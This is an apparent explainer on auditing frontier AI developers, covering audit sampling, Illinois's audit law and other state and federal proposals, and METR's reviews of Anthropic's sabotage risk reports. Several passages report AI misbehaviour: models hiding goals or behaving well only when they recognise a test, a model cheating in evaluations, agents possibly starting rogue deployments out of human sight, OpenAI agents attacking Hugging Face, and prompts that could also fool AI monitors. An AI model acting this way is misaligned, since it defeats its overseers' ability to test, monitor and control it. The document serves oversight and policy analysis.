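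If all 59 release decisions meet the criterion, the auditor can use the same zero-event formula as for catastrophes. If 5% of release decisions were lapses, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The auditor can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the lapse rate is below 5%. An auditor can check 59 release decisions in one engagement, whereas five developers would need about 12 years to accumulate 59 catastrophe-free years between them.

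But the finding is weaker than it may look:

- As many as 18 of the 400 releases could still have gone out before the test was complete. Pushing the limit from 5% down to 1% takes 299 clean decisions when the list is very long, and 0.1% takes 2,995.
- A random sample treats the company's most powerful model and a minor update as equals. Any particular release has only a 15% chance of being among the 59. Major models are few enough that an auditor can check each of them individually and keep random sampling for the rest.
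- The calculation assumes that a lapse would show up in the records. Someone who skips a test on purpose may also forge the log.
- Test X may be a bad test. The developer could run it before every release and still miss the danger it was supposed to detect.

Suppose one of the 59 releases went to customers on Monday, but its test didn't finish until Wednesday. The upper limit on the lapse rate rises to about 8%, but the auditor will learn more from asking how the lapse happened. If a manager assumed that the previous version's results carried over, other managers may have done the same, and the auditor should look for more releases like this one. If a manager knew about the rule and overrode it to meet a launch date, the problem is more serious, even though the lapse rate is the same. A useful finding would give the count, describe the lapse and its cause, and recommend a fix, such as software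 that blocks a release until its test is complete.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) makes this kind of checking a legal duty. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act closely follows the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws, and its most notable addition is the mandatory audit. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the duties to have a framework and an audit start a year later.

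The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers the same ten topics listed in California's law.

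The auditor's main task is to report whether the developer has "substantially complied with the requirements of this Section". That section requires the developer to publish a framework and follow it, so the auditor also checks whether the developer kept its own promises. The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out their responsibilities. The act doesn't define "substantially" or "material", so the first auditors will have to decide whether a developer that broke one promise out of 50 has substantially complied.

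Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the auditor doesn't have to check that they do, because this duty is outside the audited section. The audited section does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor who takes this seriously will have to look at the evidence behind a developer's claims that a model is safe, and so will partly be assessing the risk itself.

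To keep the auditor independent, the act forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and may keep the same one indefinitely. The act doesn't specify whether selling other services to the developer counts as a financial interest.

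The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and the state also receives the redacted copy. Violations include skipping the audit, making a misleading statement about risk, and failing to comply with its own framework. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to need an audit, so bad publicity will probably worry these companies more.

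In some respects, the Illinois audit is close to the most ambitious version that Homewood and colleagues describe, but in others it is close to the least ambitious.

| | Minimalist review | Comprehensive review | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm with specialists | Any competent firm with access to frontier safety expertise |
| Evidence | Charts, minutes, public statements | Also process documents, interviews, logs and model tests | All materials reasonably necessary |
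| Criteria | The framework as written | A detailed list of controls | The act and the framework as written |
| Publication | That a review took place | A summary, with details for selected parties | A summary and the redacted report |
| If the developer fails | No delay | Some actions wait until key areas comply | No delay, but a possible fine |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

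Nothing in the act stops a developer from releasing a model after a bad audit.

### Audits in California, New York and the White House Accord

California came close to requiring audits first. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described an amendment that would have required large developers to have third parties audit them yearly for compliance with their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers removed the requirement before the final text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

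The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed, requires large developers to disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators in assessing each new frontier model. A developer that involved none can comply by saying so.

New York's RAISE Act also ended up without an audit requirement, though accounts differ on how. CSIS reports that the initial bill included one and that lawmakers removed it after fierce opposition. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the state passed the requirement and then dropped it during months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. *The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, recounts that the governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that it be amended later, and that the amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York into line with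 California. New York developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

Trade groups such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress similarly argued that the audits in the Illinois bill were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or accepted safety standards. But Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. The NYU Stern Center replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that an audit against a company's own framework doesn't require a consensus on what makes a model safe. The second reply is stronger, because eighteen months is not a long time to build a profession and California's draft had allowed more than four years.

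The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026, would extend outside audits beyond Illinois, at least on paper. As National Law Review explains, the one-page document describes four layers of protection:

1. Each company has internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
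2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the internal and external reports and ensures that the company deals with what they found.

The board committee is a useful addition, since the Illinois act doesn't require one. But the accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no agency to supervise it. It also doesn't set qualifications for auditors, a test of independence, or audit methods, and it doesn't require anything to be published. "Operate as intended" is a weak criterion when the company decides what it intends. A filter designed to stop half of all dangerous requests would meet it by stopping half. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and acknowledged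 that turning the steps into law may make sense over time.

### Developers write the rules and can rewrite them

The most serious objection to compliance audits is that developers choose the promises they are audited against. The ten topics in the Illinois and California laws restrict this choice only a little, because a company has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the approach doesn't have to be good. CSIS observes that the state bills that became law were the modest ones, which mirrored what the industry already did.

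Developers can also change their promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't in place. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An auditor who found Anthropic training a model without adequate safeguards would have reported a breach of the old policy, but might find no breach of the new one.

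Defenders of compliance audits can answer that companies need to be able to revise their frameworks, because the science changes quickly and a promise from 2023 may make no sense in 2026. Both state laws require a developer to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This at least makes retreats visible to customers, employees and legislators. Auditors can help by judging each decision against the version in force on that day. Otherwise, a company could loosen a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday, and publish the change weeks later. Auditors can also list every commitment the company weakened during the year.

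I don't think this fully answers the objection, because publicity only works if someone objects to the change.

Making promises enforceable may backfire, because a developer that faces fines for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less next time. The NYU Stern Center wants states to set minimum standards for what a framework must contain, which would remove much of this problem. But someone would then have to decide how much safety is enough, and compliance audits are attractive partly because they avoid that decision.

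### Clauses that nobody can break

Some commitments are so vague that an auditor would struggle to show a developer had broken them. Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Anthropic would comply with this whether it consulted 20 experts or none. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework as "speculative", which makes it hard to establish later whether a model crossed one.

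The simplest remedy is for companies to write conditional commitments, such as a promise to consult two outside biologists whenever a model exceeds a given score. Companies that don't want to rewrite their frameworks can translate them into controls. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a company that aims to keep its safety case accurate after a model's release. The corresponding controls include designating two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter, and holding a meeting after each release. An auditor can check whether the company did each of these things without having to argue over whether the safety case is "accurate".

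The translation is imperfect, however, because a company could designate the two monitors, hold every meeting, and still have a safety case that is badly out of date. The company or a firm it hires would also usually write the controls, so developers would still be choosing their own criteria, at a more detailed level.

Auditors can also refuse to mark a clause as met when it is too vague to be broken. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers could say when they can't determine compliance, and flag the commitments that need more precise wording. A report that listed 30 clauses as met, two as broken and 18 as untestable would be much more informative than a verdict of substantial compliance. Publishing those counts would also embarrass the company into writing better clauses.

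### Box-ticking and judgement

Critics also worry that staff will concentrate on whatever the auditor checks. If the rules require test X, a team in a hurry may run the quickest version of it, and an engineer with a concern the rules don't cover may keep it to herself. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They warn that rigid controls can slow a company's response to new risks, and that employees may behave differently around the time of a review or move sensitive conversations to channels that leave no record.

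A good auditor can reduce these problems by interviewing staff privately, varying the timing of checks, and asking about dangers that the framework doesn't mention. Auditors also need judgement to assess whether senior staff are truly empowered, as Illinois requires. But the more an auditor relies on judgement, the less likely a second auditor is to reach the same conclusion, and repeatability is one of the main reasons to prefer compliance audits.

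Checklists can also force people to use their judgement. For example, a developer can require someone to record the strongest argument against a release, and require the person approving it to reply in writing. An auditor can easily confirm that the argument and the reply are on file, but has to understand the danger to know whether the reply was any good. The best evidence on whether rules like this reduce harm comes from industries that can count their injuries.

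## Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable

A developer can keep every promise in its framework and still be dangerous, because the promises may be too weak or may address outdated risks. People who favour risk-based audits conclude that the auditor has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, even though this is much harder than checking records.

The best argument in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) is about European safety standards for machinery. Engineers using these standards rank each safety function by how much risk its failure would create, and take more precautions for the higher ranks. An auditor can check that they took every precaution. But the argument that the precautions make the machine safe stays implicit, and it depends on the drafters' assumptions. For example, they assumed that safety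 functions are fairly simple, like a light barrier that shuts a machine down.

These assumptions don't hold for machine learning. Adler and Klaes note that the most critical safety functions have a target of one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Machine-learning classifiers usually get between one case in 10 and one in 1,000 wrong, even when engineers follow good practice. A company could complete every step of an updated checklist, and so pass an audit based only on that checklist, but still miss the target by a factor of ten or more.

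### One developer, two opinions

Suppose a developer promises to run three tests for weapons knowledge before each release. In the first year, according to the records, it ran all three on the right version of every model. But the tests are multiple-choice, and a model's score on them is weak evidence of whether it could guide someone through a real project. The auditor hires two biologists, who get detailed help from the model in an afternoon.

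In the second year, the developer switches to much better tests and adds a filter that the biologists can't get past in three weeks. But it publishes the change to its framework ten days after the legal deadline, and it can't find the minutes of two release meetings.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance opinion | The developer did what it promised | The developer missed a deadline and can't document two decisions |
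| Risk opinion | The remaining risk is too high | The remaining risk is acceptable for the models now in use |
| What the developer might dispute | Whether the two biologists resemble real attackers | Whether the lapses are material |

Under a law like Illinois's, this developer might pay a fine in the second year but not in the first, when it was much more dangerous. Its managers could reasonably conclude that they should spend more on record-keeping and less on tests.

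The compliance findings still matter to someone judging the risk. If the minutes are missing because nobody held the meetings, the good result in year two was partly luck, and the developer may be less lucky next time. Unlike the compliance opinion, the risk opinion also depends on the skill of the experts the auditor hires. A second auditor might have hired less skilled biologists in year one, found nothing and passed the developer. Since the two opinions use much of the same evidence, an auditor could give both at a modest extra cost, and readers would see where they differ.

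### From a threat to an opinion

To give a risk opinion, an auditor has to turn a vague worry into a statement that someone else can check. The steps below show how, using one threat and invented numbers.

1. Describe the threat. Someone who already wants to make a biological weapon asks a chatbot for help. The auditor guesses that 20 such people will make a serious attempt in the coming year.
2. Estimate the model's capability. After comparing people who work with and without the model, the auditor estimates that its help raises each person's chance of success by one percentage point.
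3. Test the safeguards. Attackers hired by the auditor get past them in 5% of sustained attempts.
4. Calculate the residual risk. Multiplying 20 by 5% by 1% gives 0.01, or about a 1% chance per year of an attack that would not otherwise have succeeded.
5. Compare the result with a threshold. If the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 1,000 per year, the developer is over the limit by a factor of ten.
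6. State the uncertainty. The auditor might consider anything from 2 to 100 attempts plausible, with a bypass rate of 1% to 20% and an increase in the chance of success of 0.1 to 5 percentage points.

The model causes one attack in 50,000 years if all three inputs are at the favourable end of their ranges, and about one a year if all three are at the unfavourable end. The inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, but even a narrower range of attack rates would probably include the threshold.

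The calculation is still useful because the auditor can work backwards from the threshold to how well the safeguards must perform. If the other two guesses are right, the developer will meet the threshold once its safeguards stop 99.5% of sustained attempts instead of 95%. The developer can work towards that figure, and a second auditor can test whether the safeguards reach it. The calculation also shows which inputs more work could improve. Another month of attacks on the filters would narrow the estimate of the bypass rate considerably, but it wouldn't reveal how many people want to build a weapon.

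An auditor has to repeat these steps for each threat and then combine the results. Any threat that nobody thought of is missing from the total, which makes the developer look safer than it is.

### Attacking a safety case

A safety case sets out this reasoning so that a reviewer can check each part. Adler and Klaes describe it as a main claim, such as "this system is acceptably safe for its intended use", supported by smaller claims that together imply it. The safety case also gives the evidence for each smaller claim and the assumptions under which the reasoning holds. In one of their examples, an infrared camera detects workers near a machine. This works only if the workers' body heat shows through their clothes, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what they wear. Because the safety case states this assumption, a reviewer can ask who checks the clothing.

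Anthropic's sabotage risk reports are similar to safety cases. "Sabotage" here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models in summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible. METR read the redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

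Anthropic wrote another report for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February 2026. This one covered eight routes to catastrophe, including backdoors hidden in code, poisoned training data for future models, and sabotage of decisions within major governments. Four general claims supported the conclusion that the risk was very low:

- Anthropic's training methods are relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous goals of its own.
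- Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests.
- Opus 4.6 is too limited at covert reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm while the company monitors it.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR judged that the redacted material had not greatly influenced its conclusions.

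METR's main objection was that the tests may not have been sensitive enough. It accepted that Anthropic had found no dangerous goals, but was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden them. A model that recognizes an artificial scenario may behave well only because it knows it is being tested. This problem may be getting worse. In November 2026, METR's *Notes* described a comparison of 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests, which found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. METR also knew of milder misbehaviour, some of which Anthropic's assessment had missed. In METR's own testing, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs, compared with five for its predecessor, although the conditions weren't identical.

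The reviewers also looked for claims that depended on the same evidence. Anthropic's arguments about three of the eight routes relied on the alignment tests, so doubts about the tests weakened all three. The reviewers noticed a similar dependence in the monitoring, because a prompt that made one copy of the model misbehave might also work on an AI monitor.

METR also looked for missing assumptions. It thought Anthropic should have stated that its conclusion holds only while no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, since another company's safeguards might be weaker.

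METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of what it could do. Many users look for impressive things a new model can do and publicise what they find, so the lack of dramatic demonstrations is decent evidence that the model had limited capabilities. A few weeks without a major incident is much weaker evidence about sabotage, which could be rare, delayed or hidden.

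Anthropic also revised its report in response to the review, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. However, Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, and METR wants to remove that right from future agreements.

### When the conclusion is better than the evidence

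METR disagreed more strongly with another part of Anthropic's risk assessment. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, and reported that none thought it could.

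METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified several problems with the survey. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "below 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. In the survey's introduction, Anthropic told employees that it would use their answers to help decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold. Five of the 16 employees initially gave more worrying answers, and Anthropic followed up with those five but not with the others. According to METR (2026), Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer, and METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

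The reviewers also saw a gap in the logic. A model that can't fully automate AI research might still speed it up enough to be dangerous.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but said the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish it. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information.

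By rating the evidence and the conclusion separately, METR told readers that Anthropic was probably right this time but that its method might fail on a stronger model. A single pass-or-fail verdict would not have conveyed both points. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, already existed when METR published the review in May, and the review explicitly did not cover it.

In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage and revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. A good compliance audit might have found that gap, because it was a failure of a control the company thought it had.

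The August report still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before. METR then spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and concluded in November that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Progress had sped up even though Anthropic's researchers were still mostly using AI as an assistant, so the gap that METR had pointed out in the spring did matter.

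### Four companies at once

METR's reviews of Anthropic began with the company's own argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, instead began with METR's own question of whether the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape human control. METR studied the companies' most capable internal models and how staff used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without humans knowing.

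This can be consistent with METR's review from March, which accepted that persistent rogue deployments of Opus 4.6 inside Anthropic contributed little to the risk of catastrophe. Agents might be able to start a small rogue deployment but not to keep it going or do much damage with it. Auditors therefore have to specify precisely which scenario their risk opinion covers. A reader told only whether agents could run without permission, or only whether they could cause a catastrophe that way, may be too frightened or too reassured.

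No company had to approve the public report, but METR described the exercise as a pilot and cautioned that it wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. METR has since suggested a standard set of questions in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Reviewers would study a developer's internal incidents and whether its training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. They would also assess whether the developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research.

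### Deciding where to look

For risk-led planning, accountants have a formula that helps them decide how much testing to do:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor signs off on a claim that is seriously wrong. This happens only if the claim contains a serious error (inherent risk), the company's own checks miss it (control risk), and the auditor's tests also miss it (detection risk). The auditor estimates the first two risks, then does enough testing to reduce the third to the required level.

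Suppose a developer claims that it gives access to its model weights only to people who are entitled to it. The auditor considers the claim seriously wrong if at least 5% of access grants are improper. Companies often get this wrong, so the auditor sets inherent risk at 80%, and sets control risk at 50% because the developer's own checks are mediocre. To keep audit risk to 5%, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. A random sample of 41 grants is enough, because if 5% of grants were improper, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.95⁴¹, or about 12%. If the developer's checks were good enough to justify a control risk of 20%, a sample of 23 would be enough.

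If the auditor's estimates are wrong, the formula's result will be too. If the auditor assumes a control risk of 20% and samples 23 grants, but the developer's checks actually catch nothing, the chance of a wrong sign-off is about 25%, five times what the auditor intended. Accountants can refine such estimates over many similar audits, because errors in a company's accounts are often discovered later. An auditor of AI developers has few earlier audits to learn from, so percentages such as 80% and 50% are judgements rather than measurements. Many auditors would do better to use "high", "medium" and "low", which are enough to rank areas by how much testing they need.

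The multiplication also gives the wrong result if the auditor relies on the developer's own tools, because if both use the same software to look for improper grants, they will probably miss the same ones. A low audit risk doesn't mean a low risk of catastrophe, since an auditor could be 95% sure that a claim about access is accurate without knowing whether the access controls would stop a spy agency.

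Developers can also do this kind of planning themselves through internal audit, a function that examines a company from within and reports directly to its board. Gomez and colleagues propose that it work at three levels. At the model level, auditors check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model behaves, and whether filters still work under attack. At the system level, they examine the protections around the deployed model, such as logging, access controls and incident response. At the governance level, they look at who makes decisions, who can overrule them and how warnings reach senior leaders.

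Gomez and colleagues rate model-level audits "high" on cost, friction with releases and how quickly their findings go out of date. They rate system-level audits "medium" on all three and governance-level audits "low". The findings that last longest are therefore the least directly related to the danger. It makes sense to examine governance perhaps once a year, and to repeat model-level work whenever a major model or a new type of attack appears.

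An in-house audit team poses less of a security risk than an outside firm but may be less independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a hybrid, in which an in-house chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. But even a very good internal audit function reports to the board, so it gives the public no assurance unless the company publishes the findings or an outsider checks them.

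### Duties to judge risk in Europe, and a proposal from OpenAI

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further than the American state laws in requiring a judgement about risk. Signatories must define in advance which systemic risks (the Act's term for large-scale harms) they will accept, and justify their criteria. They must then apply the criteria with a safety margin, and may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find the risk acceptable. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or they search for an evaluator and can't find one.

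The company still decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, and the outside evaluators test models but don't have to give an opinion on the whole company. Gomez and colleagues point out that the Code also requires signatories to make the board or a similar body responsible for assurance about their risk management, but doesn't specify who does the checking. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's systemic risk assessment process to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models.

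In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before large training runs. Most frameworks ask for one much later, but agents can do damage long before a release. In July, OpenAI's own agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. After that attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

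A safety case for a training run is harder to make than one for a release, because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer has to argue from smaller models, forecasts of the new model's capabilities, and the strength of its containment. A reviewer can test the containment in advance, but the forecasts are harder to check. The developer would also need to update the case as training progresses.

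### Can anyone calibrate these judgements?

An auditor who puts the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 may never find out whether the estimate was 100 times too low, because there are no catastrophes to count.

Auditors can get feedback on the smaller judgements that go into the estimate. They can predict how long a team of attackers will need to get past a filter, or which tasks a model will fail, and learn the answer within weeks. METR criticised Anthropic's sabotage report for making few falsifiable predictions of this kind. Forecasters have already had some feedback on their predictions about the speed of research. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. If METR's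 later estimate of about two times is right, both forecasts were too conservative, and the forecasters can adjust.

This is a partial answer, because someone with an excellent record of predicting which filters will fail could still be badly wrong about how often a failed filter leads to mass casualties.

### When experts disagree

Auditors are more likely to disagree about risk than about compliance, and a regulator can hardly punish a company based on an opinion that another expert would reject.

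Some disagreements shrink once people find out where they come from, as with estimates of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's work. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, while a technical document for one of the company's models estimated that progress had accelerated 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. METR's figure was higher than 1.7 because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate based on benchmark scores alone as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

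Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a similar measure on its own models and found only a small increase in the rate of progress. The results may disagree because the companies really differ or because one of the analyses is misleading. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details could help others go faster.

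An auditor in this position should report the range and explain which inputs affect it most. For important decisions, a regulator could also pay two teams to estimate the risk separately and publish both results. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, that would be useful evidence that the risk is poorly understood.

### Thresholds nobody has agreed on

Even a perfect estimate of risk doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 might seem tolerable to a company's customers and outrageous to people who get none of the benefits. A legal standard of "acceptable" risk, such as the one in the proposed FRONTIER Act, leaves whoever applies it to decide how much risk is acceptable.

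Companies' own thresholds can be just as unclear, and a threshold is of little use if people who know all the relevant facts can still disagree about whether a company has crossed it. METR complained that Anthropic never specified how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count as a sign of dangerous goals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After METR's November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

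Auditors shouldn't fill this gap with their own preferences. How much danger the public should bear is a political choice, and legislators or regulators are better placed to make it. Until they do, an auditor can report the estimated risk without calling it acceptable, or compare it with several possible thresholds. The auditor can also compare it with the developer's own threshold and state separately whether that threshold is reasonable.

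### Who bears the burden of proof?

These problems usually leave the auditor with inconclusive evidence, so the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. After an inconclusive audit, the developer must wait if it has to show that the model is safe, but can go ahead if critics have to show that the model is dangerous.

When METR reviewed the survey of 16 employees, it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion for other reasons, and nothing was halted. If Anthropic had been required to prove its case from the evidence in its own report, the same review would have counted as a failure.

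Developers usually know far more about their models than anyone else and can produce evidence more easily, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on them. Releasing a dangerous model could also do far more harm than delaying a safe one. Suppose delaying a safe model costs society $1 billion, releasing a dangerous one costs $1 trillion, and the delay would prevent the harm. Waiting is then better whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1 in 1,000, so an auditor who is 99% sure the model is safe should still recommend a delay.

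But this reasoning could block almost every model, because evidence about catastrophic risk rarely justifies 99.9% confidence. A delay is useful only if someone uses it to learn something or fix a problem. Delaying a model that could find cures or repair security flaws may also cost far more than $1 billion.

A reasonable compromise is to shift the burden of proof to developers as models become more capable. A developer could release a weak model unless someone identified a specific danger, but would need a convincing safety case once a model passed a capability threshold. People could still disagree about whether a model had passed it. If the threshold were a doubling in the speed of research, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would include values below and above it. The rule therefore also has to specify who gets the benefit of the doubt when test results are unclear, and developers shouldn't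 get it merely because their tests have become too easy to measure what the model can do.

Deadlines can also decide who bears the burden of proof, often without much debate. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed a proposal that would require CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. An understaffed agency would therefore let models through without a finished evaluation. If developers had to wait for the result, they would have a strong reason to want the agency well staffed.

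## Making private verifiers or insurers answer for outcomes

A government that can't hire enough experts to judge developers itself could license private firms to do it, and revoke the licences of firms that judge badly. Supporters of this approach think legislators shouldn't write technical safety rules for AI. As AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains, they argue that officials understand frontier systems less well than developers do, and that rules fixed in advance can't keep up with the technology. Private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would give them a reason to keep improving their standards.

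Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic call this idea "regulatory markets". The policy analyst Dean Ball calls his version "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision, and a nonprofit named Fathom has turned Ball's version into a model law. The proposals share a basic design:

1. The government decides which outcomes it wants, such as a limit on how often a certain harm occurs.
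2. It licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs) that can show how they would achieve those outcomes.
3. Each developer picks an IVO, which examines the developer and either certifies it or refuses.
4. The government watches the results, and an IVO whose clients cause too much harm loses its licence.

The versions differ in how much power the verifier has. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator penalise a developer without dropping it as a client. Fathom's proposal doesn't include this power, so a verifier's main way to discipline a client is to drop it and lose its fees.

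The design can adapt faster than compliance audits. A verifier that invents a better test for weapons knowledge can start using it next week, whereas a legislature might take years to add it to a statute.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply this design to the largest American developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and in September it was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

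Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO to give an opinion on risk. The IVO would assess the developer continuously, including its internal use of models, and report at least every six months.

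The IVO judges whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation that ensures a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This sets a limit on acceptable risk, but a permissive one. Suppose a model will probably bring $500 billion in benefits and has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $200 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if another $1 billion of safeguards would halve the risk, because the definition compares total benefits with total risk and doesn't cover whether more safety would be worth its cost. The verifier would also have to forecast the model's economic benefits, and experts in biology or computer security have no special skill at that.

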